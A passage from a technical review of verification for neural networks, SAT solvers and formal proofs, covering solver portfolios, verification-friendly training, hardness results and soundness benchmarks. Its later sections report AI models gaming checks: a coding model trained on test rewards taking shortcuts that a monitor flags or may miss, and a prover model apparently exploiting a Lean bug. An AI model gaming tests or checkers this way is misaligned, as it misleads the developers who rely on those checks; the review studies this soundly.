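However, a search can target the whole portfolio. Fravel and colleagues ran a new search against four solvers that use different methods, including march, and scored each formula by the time the fastest of them took. The hardest formula it found took even the fastest solver 1.36 seconds, more than 130 times as long as a typical formula. The search against the original three solvers had reached 12.0 seconds, so the more varied portfolio reduced the difficulty that a search of this size could find but did not remove it. The theorem of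 Gutfreund and colleagues also applies to a fixed portfolio of fast solvers, because such a portfolio is itself a fast solver.

Instances evolved to slow one solver may also be hard for others. *Universally Hard Hamiltonian Cycle Problem Instances* (Sleegers, Thomson and van den Berg, 2022) tested graphs that Sleegers and van den Berg had earlier evolved to slow a single algorithm, and found them hard for all six major algorithms of the same general type. All six use backtracking, extending a route until it gets stuck and then undoing the last steps. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a portfolio of similar solvers than against relying on a varied one.

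The verifier can use the same kind of search to improve its solver portfolio. *Evolving Parallel Algorithm Portfolios via Potential-Aware Instance Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes that portfolios built from a small set of training instances often fail on new ones. A common remedy is to generate instances that the current portfolio handles badly and improve the portfolio on them. Whoever moves last has an advantage, because a producer who can measure how long the verifier's final portfolio takes can search for its weaknesses, but a verifier that adds a solver after the artifact is fixed may avoid them.

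A varied portfolio of solvers should help more when the search is for performance, because such a search doesn't reward an artifact for defeating every solver. The portfolio will then fail only where its members' weaknesses happen to coincide. But if it accepts the first answer, a bad artifact gets through whenever any one solver wrongly reports a proof first, so each extra solver adds a possible source of false acceptances. Requiring the fastest solver to supply a certificate, and checking it with a separate program, would keep the gain in speed and remove the need to trust every solver.

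## How training changes the cost of verifying a neural network

Training usually optimizes a neural network only for its predictions, so researchers have to measure how it affects verification time. One way is to time the same verifier on networks trained in different ways.

Tjeng and colleagues did this with several digit classifiers, including the one described at the start, and again looked for misclassifications when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. All the networks had some robustness training. *Adversarial training* searches for harmful changes to each training image and trains the network on the altered images. *Certified training* calculates an upper limit on the harm any permitted change could do and trains the network to lower it. For some networks, this limit came from a linear program, and for one it came from a semidefinite program, a more general kind of optimization problem.

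| Training method | Units | Unstable units (average) | Average time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified, linear program | 4,804 | 121 | 3.52 s |
| Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 135.74 s |
| Certified, linear program | 48,064 | 312 | 46.33 s |
| Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.69 s |
| Certified, semidefinite program | 500 | 298 | 312.43 s |

The two networks with 4,804 units differ only in their weights, but the adversarially trained one took about 39 times as long to verify. The paper's text gives this difference as two orders of magnitude. The true gap is probably larger than 39 times, because the solver stopped after 1,200 seconds, a limit it reached on about 3% of the images for the adversarially trained network and on none for the other.

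A small minority of images caused most of this difference. For both networks, the verifier settled at least half of the images without splitting any units. But on the hardest 1% of images, it examined more than 20,000 cases for the adversarially trained network. A researcher who timed only ten random images would have about a one in three chance of missing the hardest tenth.

Training method also mattered more than size. The network with 500 units took almost seven times as long to verify as the one with 48,064, although they had similar numbers of unstable units. Part of the reason may be how many labels the verifier could rule out early. It can rule out a label if its highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score. The verifier ruled out an average of almost seven of the ten labels for the large network and none for the small one.

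A network that is easy for one verifier may be hard for another. The small network's training suited a method based on the semidefinite program, which certified 372 images on which the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues ran out of time. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar mismatch between the two kinds of certified training. When researchers applied either kind's certificates to a network trained for the other, they could prove robustness for very few images, less than 10% in one direction.

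### Why training for robustness can help

A linear network shows why robust training might make verification easier. If its output is a weighted sum of the pixels and each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, that sum is 1, so the output can change by at most 0.1. Adversarial training penalizes such changes, so it favours small weights and sets many of them close to zero. Smaller weights limit how much the input to a ReLU can change, which makes the unit more likely to stay on, or stay off, for every allowed change to the pixels.

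Training for accuracy alone doesn't directly penalize sensitivity to small changes in the input, so it lacks this benefit. Even adversarial training is often not enough. When Xiao and colleagues ran the verifier on an adversarially trained digit classifier, with a limit of one hour per image, the verifier proved robustness for only 19 of the first 100 test images. They then added further steps one at a time.

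| Training method | Test accuracy | Unstable units | Average solving time | Images proved robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 19% |
| + penalty on the size of weights | 99.00% | 505 | 22 s | 82.17% |
| + removing weights near zero | 98.99% | 503 | 12 s | 89.13% |
| + removing units that rarely switch | 98.94% | 278 | 6.4 s | 91.58% |
| + stability term | 98.68% | 101 | 0.49 s | 94.33% |

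The solving times in the first two rows aren't directly comparable, because the verifier's time limit dropped to two minutes per image from the second row on. The share of images proved robust is more informative. It rose from 19% to 82% despite the much shorter limit, and test accuracy fell by only 0.17 percentage points.

The penalty on weights is a form of *regularization*, which developers often use to keep networks simple. These results support the idea that simpler networks are easier to verify, but they also show that simplicity bias alone was not enough. Adversarial training found networks with almost the same accuracy and a third as many unstable units only after the researchers added the penalty.

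Developers can also simplify a network after training by setting its smallest weights to zero. Tjeng and colleagues did this to the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second layer of the slow network with 500 units. The average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Removing 90% of the first layer's weights cut the time to 22 seconds, but the test error rose to 4.93%. The share of images for which the verifier found a harmful change also rose, from 14.36% to 17.97%, so some of the weights that slowed verification had contributed to the network's performance.

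### Rewarding stable units

The stability term in the last row of Xiao and colleagues' results rewards stable units directly. For each training image, the procedure calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input to every unit over all permitted changes. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is stable. Simply counting the unstable units would not work as a penalty, because training relies on how the score responds to tiny changes in the weights, and a count usually doesn't respond at all. Xiao and colleagues therefore give each unit a smooth penalty:

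penalty = −tanh(1 + l × u)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If a unit's input lies between l = 1 and u = 3, l × u is 3 and the penalty is almost −1. With bounds of −1 and 3, l × u is −3 and the penalty is about 0.96. Lowering the penalty therefore tends to move both bounds to the same side of zero. The developer chooses how much weight to give the penalty relative to correct predictions.

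On digits, the penalty term made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With a heavier penalty, one network became 65 times faster to verify than the same network trained without the penalty, and its test accuracy was one percentage point lower.

The cost was much higher on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the results for changes of up to 8 out of 255 in each colour value.

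| Share of test images | Without the stability term | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classified correctly when unaltered | 50.69% | 40.45% |
| Still classified correctly under a strong attack | 31.28% | 26.78% |
| Proved robust within two minutes | 7.09% | 20.27% |
| Undecided after two minutes | 26.37% | 2.47% |

The stability term nearly tripled the share of images proved robust, although the network became less accurate and withstood the attack on fewer images. The gain came mainly from faster verification, which let the verifier finish many proofs it had previously abandoned. A developer would choose the network trained with this term if they were selecting for proven robustness rather than for accuracy or resistance to the attack.

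Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, trained small networks with the same technique and found a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, three architectures reached test accuracies of 45% to 51% with adversarial training, but 32% to 37% when the training also included the stability term and pruning. On digits, the accuracy ranges were almost the same with and without these additions. Two datasets are too few to establish a trend, but making a network provable may well reduce accuracy more on harder tasks.

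### Larger networks and harder proofs

Xiao and colleagues also trained larger networks with the stability term, in three settings for digits and two for photographs. In all five, the larger network was more accurate and withstood attacks on more images than the smaller one, but in four, the verifier proved a smaller share of images robust. The biggest drop was on digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Test accuracy rose from 97.33% to 97.54%, but the share proved robust fell from 80.68% to 59.60%, and the verifier left about 24% of the images undecided.

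This is some evidence that networks with better scores can take longer to verify. The evidence is weak, because size alone may have caused the slowdown. The larger networks also trained with looser bounds on their units, and the researchers verified them on only 1,000 images. A more direct test would time a verifier at several points during an ordinary training run, while accuracy improves and the architecture stays the same. Neither Tjeng and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues did this.

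### Training with interval bounds

Training recalculates the bounds on every unit many times, so the calculation must be fast. The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*, which bounds each unit separately, using only the bounds on the units before it, as in the two-unit example at the start. For the network relu(x + 2) + relu(2 − x), with x between 0 and 1, it puts the output between 3 and 5, although the output is always 4. Xiao and colleagues use a tighter version. Because both units are always on, it can add x + 2 and 2 − x before calculating the bounds, which gives exactly 4.

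Developers can also use interval arithmetic for certified training. For a picture of a 7, the training procedure calculates the lowest score that the label "7" could receive under any permitted change, and the highest score that each other label could receive. It then adjusts the weights to raise the first and lower the others. Once the lowest score for "7" is above the highest score for every other label, the intervals prove that the network is robust on that picture, and anyone can check this by repeating the calculation. Training therefore produces both a network and a quick proof, at least for the images where it succeeds. Xiao and colleagues cite later work by Gowal and colleagues, who combined interval training with an exact verifier to obtain provably robust networks.

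Certified training also tends to reduce accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues verified four networks with the same architecture, each trained with the linear-program method to withstand larger changes than the last.

| Largest change per pixel | Test error on unaltered images | Unstable units | Average time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 121 | 3.5 s |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 116 | 7.3 s |
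| 0.3 | 11.40% | 151 | 5.1 s |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 173 | 5.1 s |

Larger permitted changes would normally make more units unstable. Training kept the number of unstable units fairly low, so verification stayed fast, but the test error rose almost fourteenfold. The largest network in the study, with 107,496 units, shows the same tradeoff on photographs. The solver reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the photographs, but the network misclassified about 73% of them even without alterations.

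Early certified networks lost accuracy partly because of limitations in their training methods, and better methods can reduce this loss. Among the results that Xiao and colleagues collected for photographs with changes of about 8 steps, one certified network classified only 28.67% of the unaltered images correctly and was provably robust on 21.78%. A network by Mirman and colleagues reached 54.20% and 35.20%, although they tested it on only 500 images and with slightly smaller changes.

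Tighter bounds describe a network more accurately, but training with them gave mixed results in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. In all five settings, the share of images proved robust was at least slightly larger for networks trained with the stability term and the tighter bounds. But on photographs with changes of up to 8 steps, the network trained with looser bounds was more accurate, at 46.19% against 40.45%, and withstood attacks on more images. The two networks were also trained on different numbers of images per step, so the bounds may not explain the whole difference.

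### The networks people choose to verify

Since 2020, researchers have compared neural-network verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won, as it had the year before. It bounds a network's outputs quickly on a graphics processor and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second.

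The networks in VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition, are a poor guide to how hard ordinary networks are to verify, because people often adapt them to suit the verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the same principle as language models. Their proposers used only two or three layers because transformers are difficult to verify. The networks classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The proposers of an object-detection benchmark similarly replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network.

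The transformer benchmark also leaves out images that a simple method could already verify and images on which an attack succeeded. Leaving out the easily verified images makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of images, while shrinking the networks makes it easier than a sample of ordinary transformers. A tool's success rate on this benchmark would therefore be weak evidence of how it performs on random images or ordinary transformers.

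The benchmark with the most parameters uses VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It has only 18 instances, which range from changing a single pixel to changing every value in the image. Its inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that verifiers can prove a network of this size robust in general. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition, "challenging certified training", has 60 instances on six networks. The name suggests that its proposers expect some networks to be difficult to verify even after training designed to make them provable.

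One benchmark would allow a direct comparison of training methods. The team behind the verifier CORA trained a single architecture on each of three datasets in three ways: ordinary training, interval training, and a method that trains on whole sets of inputs. The studies by Tjeng and Xiao mostly lack networks trained in the ordinary way. The competition is meant to rank verifiers, so its score for this benchmark combines all nine networks. Learning how training affects verification would require separating the results by training method.

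Another benchmark shows that two networks can compute exactly the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. Its generator, Relusplitter, takes a network and makes stable units unstable without changing what the network computes. As an illustration of how this is possible, suppose that the input z to a unit always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is always on, so its output is z. One can replace it with

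2 + relu(z − 2) − relu(2 − z)

which also equals z. But z − 2 lies between −1 and 1, so the replacement has two unstable units where the original had one stable unit. A score based only on predictions is the same for both versions, so it gives training no reason to prefer the one that is easier to verify. Which version training finds would then depend on side effects, such as how many weight settings produce each one.

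### How hard it is to find a robust network

Developers who want a network that is both accurate and provable have to search for suitable weights. Marro and Lombardi compare the difficulty of two problems for ReLU classifiers:

- **Attacking a network:** given the weights and an image, does some permitted change alter the label? This is NP-complete.
- **Finding robust weights:** given an architecture and an image, do some permitted weights exist for which no permitted change alters the label? This is complete for Σ₂P, the class of problems that NP could solve if it had instant answers to other NP problems.

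Σ₂P contains both NP and coNP, and most theorists expect it to be larger than either. Finding robust weights is harder because it includes a second problem, checking that the weights work against every change. An attacker needs to find only one change that works against the finished network. Even with a perfect verifier that answered instantly, the developer would still face a search for which nobody expects an efficient algorithm in the worst case.

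Marro and Lombardi's proof starts with a logical formula whose variables form two groups. The question is whether some setting of the first group makes the formula false for every setting of the second. They turn the first group into the network's weights and the second into changes to the image, and build the network so that a change alters the label exactly when the formula is true. Robust weights then correspond to a setting of the first group that makes the answer yes.

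The theorem needs the word "permitted" because a network that gives every image the same label is always robust. Marro and Lombardi therefore allow each problem to include a quick test that the weights must pass. Their proof requires only that each weight that can vary be 0 or 1, but a test could also demand correct labels on a set of training images. (Their printed definition says that passing the test "implies" robustness, which weights that fail the test would satisfy trivially. The proof uses the intended meaning, that the weights pass the test and are robust.)

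The theorem also limits what developers can achieve by requiring proofs. Suppose that whenever robust weights existed, some robust weights also had a short proof of robustness in a fixed format. The weights and proof together would be a short certificate, so deciding whether robust weights exist would be in NP, which would imply NP = coNP. So if NP and coNP differ, then for some architectures and tests, robust weights exist but none have a short proof. In those cases, a rule that accepts only networks with short proofs would reject every robust network. This is stronger than the earlier result that some individual networks lack short proofs, because developers can't solve the problem by choosing different weights.

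These are worst-case results about specially constructed networks. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that robust training may be feasible in particular circumstances, and the certified digit classifiers show that it sometimes is. They still think the asymmetry helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences against adversarial examples. That is plausible, but they also list simpler advantages for attackers, who can study the finished network and concentrate on one image at a time, while the developer has to protect many images without making the network much less accurate.

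Marro and Lombardi propose avoiding the harder problem by checking robustness when someone uses the network. Their system, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on every input and flags the input if a small change could alter its label. If an attacker slightly changes an image so that the network labels it differently, the system flags the altered image, because the original is only a small change away and has a different label. The developer doesn't have to find weights that are robust everywhere, but a less robust network leads to more flagged inputs for a person or a slower system to handle.

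This approach moves the computation needed for verification from training to each use. Marro and Lombardi's experiments suggest that this computation could be substantial even for small networks. They searched for the smallest harmful change to about 2,250 images from each dataset, using networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The exact solver failed to establish the smallest change for 12% of the digits and 16% of the photographs on average, and the project took about 45,000 processor-core hours. A group of faster attacks found changes that were on average only 2% to 5% larger than the smallest. Such attacks could flag many fragile inputs with little computation, but they offer no guarantee. To keep the guarantee, the system would also have to flag every input on which the exact solver ran out of time.

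## When the artifact that passes is wrong

A developer can see a timeout but gets no warning when a verifier accepts an artifact that lacks the property. The share of accepted artifacts that are bad depends on the verifier's error rate and on how rare good artifacts are among the candidates.

### A small error rate and a rare success

Suppose a verifier accepts every good artifact and one in every million bad ones. If 90% of candidates are good, ten million candidates include nine million good ones and one million bad ones. The verifier accepts all the good ones and, on average, one bad one, so about one accepted artifact in nine million is bad.

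Now suppose the task is much harder and only one candidate in a hundred million is good. Out of a hundred million candidates, the verifier accepts the good one and about 100 bad ones, so about 99% of accepted artifacts are bad, even though the verifier is as reliable as before. Doctors face the same problem when they use an accurate test to screen for a very rare disease.

In general, if a share p of candidates is good and the verifier wrongly accepts a share f of the bad ones, the share of bad artifacts among those it accepts is

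(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

When good artifacts are rare, the share of accepted artifacts that are bad depends almost entirely on the ratio of f to p. Keeping that share below 1% in the harder task would require an f of about one in ten billion. A perfectly sound verifier avoids the problem because it never accepts a bad artifact (f = 0), but it guarantees only that the artifact satisfies the property someone wrote down.

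The calculation also treats f as fixed, but f can change with how candidates are generated if the verifier's errors are concentrated on one kind of artifact. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts only one kind of bad artifact, which makes up one in a million bad candidates under random sampling. Then f is one in a million. A search that adjusts its candidates towards whatever passes may end up producing mostly that kind, which would bring f close to 1.

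### Networks with planted flaws

It is hard to measure how often neural network verifiers wrongly accept a property, because usually nobody knows whether the property holds. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool had found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built test cases with known flaws. They trained 26 small networks of nine architectures on random data. For each network, they chose ten inputs and a point near each, and trained it to mislabel those points but correctly label any other nearby point that an attack could find. They then ran much stronger attacks and kept the 206 of the 260 flaws that those attacks missed. Many verifiers try a quick attack before starting a proof, so an easily found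 flaw would not have tested the proof procedure. Each network also came with ten inputs without planted flaws, so that developers could not assume that every instance had one.

They tested four verifiers in seven versions or settings.

| Verifier | Flawed instances wrongly accepted | Architectures affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 of 206 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 of 206 | 1 |
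| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 of 206 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 of 206 | 1 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | 2 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | 0 |

The last two could not handle the vision transformers, which account for the other 20 flaws. When splitting on units, α,β-CROWN wrongly accepted 10 of the 20 flawed instances on one architecture and none of the 186 on the others. A developer who tried many architectures and kept the one with the most proofs might therefore have chosen the one on which the verifier was wrong.

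The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a software library that both use to calculate bounds, so requiring the two tools to agree would have given little protection. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. PyRAT made no such errors, but it also proved nothing about the unflawed inputs on the affected architecture, so requiring its agreement would have blocked the false acceptances there only by rejecting every network.

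A bug can also make a verifier look better than its competitors. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs for all 20 unflawed vision-transformer inputs, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none, so anyone choosing a verifier by counting proofs would have preferred Marabou. Zhou and colleagues think these proofs are probably unsound too.

These results don't give an error rate for ordinary networks, since the researchers designed the flaws to be hard to find. Even if a verifier made no errors on n independent flawed instances, one could be 95% confident only that its error rate on such instances is below about 3/n, which is about 1.5% for 206 instances. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million instances without an error.

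The benchmark can also miss serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to skip a random share of the new cases after each split. On the four networks they tried, the benchmark exposed the change only when the share reached 38% to 45%.

The annual competition now includes a version of this benchmark. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance in the 2025 edition had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably meant a bug. A tool could pass that version by never reporting a proof, which is a reason to include unflawed inputs, as the original benchmark did. Ladner and colleagues list a residual network, in which some connections skip layers, among the 2026 additions.

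### Networks with known proofs

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, took the opposite approach and built networks that are robust by design. In a simplified version of one construction, the correct label's score is

0.1 + relu(s + 0.1) − relu(s − 0.1)

and every other label scores 0. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the first ReLU is always at least as large as the second, and the score is at least 0.1. But if s can be anywhere between −1 and 1, a verifier that bounds each ReLU separately finds only that the score is at least −0.8. The actual test networks combine many such pairs. None of the five verifiers tested proved more than 36 of the 46 instances of this kind, although a person can prove them all in one line.

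Across all the constructions, the researchers ran the five verifiers on 225 instances, a total of 1,125 runs.

| Outcome | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Correct proof of robustness | 765 |
| Timeout or "unknown" | 166 |
| Program error or unsupported network | 186 |
| Wrong claim that the network is not robust | 8 |

Marabou made five of the wrong claims, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them to limits of numerical precision, for instance when the permitted change was 99.9% of the smallest harmful one. Such errors cause a good network to be rejected. Because every network in this set was meant to be robust, the main test could not reveal false acceptances. In a separate test on networks known not to be robust, they found a bug that made one verifier, which they don't name, report false proofs. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

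The known answers are not all equally certain. For 31 instances, the answer depends on an optimization solver that calculates the smallest harmful change. For another 22, it depends on a numerical search that started from 50 random points and found no violation. The benchmark therefore relies on numerical software more than its one-line proofs suggest.

### Passing the tests without meeting the intent

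Developers of coding agents usually check programs with tests, which cover only selected cases. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) measured what happens when such tests become the training reward. The team gave a model software problems that people had already fixed and rewarded it when its own fix passed the tests. An automatic monitor reviewed the record of each attempt for signs that the model had taken a shortcut to the answer instead of working it out. In one training run, the team also reduced the reward when the monitor found such signs.

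The table gives averages over three benchmarks, as shares of all attempts.

| Training | Passed the tests | Passed, not flagged | Passed, but flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the monitor | 68.8% | 40.2% | 28.6% |
| With the monitor | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.6% |

About 42% of the passes from the model trained without the monitor were flagged. Anyone who looked only at the pass rate would still have chosen that model on each of the three benchmarks. During its training, the pass rate could rise even as the share of unflagged passes fell, and that share dropped sharply late in the run.

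A fix obtained by a shortcut may still work, so the flagged share is not a count of faulty programs. Unflagged fixes may also be wrong in ways the tests miss. The team used the same monitor to train the model and to score the result, so the monitored model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses, and its true figure could be higher than 0.6%. To reduce this risk, the team regularly reviewed new attempts and added the shortcuts they found to the monitor.

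A separate analysis of training attempts shows why rewarding passes can encourage shortcuts. The average pass rate was 60%. Of seven suspicious behaviours, five were associated with a lower pass rate and two with a higher one. The more successful of those two appeared in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of these passed. Its correlation with passing was 0.05, which a researcher could easily overlook. This is direct evidence that, for this kind of check, some artifacts that pass for the wrong reason score well, as the argument about optimization requires.

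The tests were sometimes wrong as well. Some checked behaviour unrelated to the written task, and others required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. A correct solution would fail such tests, so repeated failure doesn't always mean a task is difficult. A web page can also run without errors and still look bad or respond wrongly to clicks. When an automatic judge scored pages from their code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this, and the model trained with it scored higher on test tasks.

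The Qwen Team concludes from these results that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers must keep improving the verifier. The experiments support this for tests and automatic judges, which are not sound verifiers. The team also cites Rice's theorem, but the theorem doesn't rule out a fixed, sound verifier that accepts only programs with proofs.

### Proofs that should not have counted

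Formal proofs can avoid the gaps in tests, but only if the software that checks them works. In 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes proofs in Lean. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, doubted some of the model's published proofs. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a message on the Lean community's chat forum, Jason Rute (2025) collected the problems and reported that at least three proofs depended on a bug in Lean's front end, the part that reads a proof and reports errors. He believed that the model had learned to write proofs that triggered the bug.

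Zhu (2025) quotes Kim Morrison's explanation that Lean had failed to display an error message. The mistake was to treat the absence of an error message as proof of success. Morrison said this was "not a soundness bug", because nobody could use the apparent result to prove anything else, so it did not mean that Lean's logic was inconsistent.

Others could repair this by rechecking the proofs with different software. In a discussion among Poiroux, Rute and Baksys (2025), Rute proposed independently checking all the model's solutions. Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, lists a separate proof checker, SafeVerify, with a version adapted for this purpose. Rechecking is possible because a formal proof remains available after its first check, so a better checker can examine it later.

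More serious checking errors occur. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that let stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 accept a bogus proof of that theorem.

A second proof checker doesn't help when the proof is valid but the theorem is not the intended one. Rute and Zhu (2025) discuss a problem in miniF2F, a collection of mathematical exercises written in Lean, whose formal version contained a mistake. DeepSeek's model proved the mistaken version, and neither its developers nor the team behind another prover had noticed the error. Any sound checker would accept that proof because it proves the statement as written, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the original exercise to catch the mistake.

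*ProofGate* argues that reported success rates for such models mix up three questions: whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, and whether the statement is vacuous. A statement is vacuous if, for example, its assumptions contradict each other, since anything then follows from them. The audit includes 635 proofs of miniF2F problems, some by DeepSeek's model and the rest by Kimina-Prover. It checks each question separately because a proof can pass one check and fail another.

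### Why a faster solver would not help

Worst-case hardness causes timeouts. A faster solver reduces them but does little about false acceptances. Suppose that, in the earlier task where one candidate in a hundred million is good, a slow verifier runs out of time on half of the good ones.

| Verifier | Good artifacts accepted | Bad artifacts accepted | Share of accepted artifacts that are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
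| Slow | 50% | 1 in a million | 99.5% |
| Fast | 100% | 1 in a million | 99.0% |
| Slow, with fewer errors | 50% | 1 in 10 billion | 2.0% |

Removing every timeout on good artifacts barely changes the result, while lowering the error rate makes most accepted artifacts good. A faster verifier can even do harm if the developer uses the saved time to search more candidates, which gives the search more chances to find the verifier's errors.

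A small proof checker, as in proof-carrying code, can lower the error rate because people can inspect a short program much more thoroughly than a long one. Some network verifiers already produce proofs that separate software can check. But Zhou and colleagues note that this method works only with a particular verifier and cannot test most others. Running a second checker can lower the error rate further, but not if the two share faulty code, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did.

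Neither remedy helps with a badly chosen property, since even a perfect verifier accepts a bad artifact that satisfies it. The developer needs a better property, which is sometimes easy to add. For example, the network that labels every image "cat" satisfies the robustness property, but it fails if the developer also requires correct labels on 1,000 ordinary images, which takes only 1,000 runs of the network to check. Other gaps take more work to close, because a property that covers more of what people want may also be harder to prove, which brings back the risk of timeouts.
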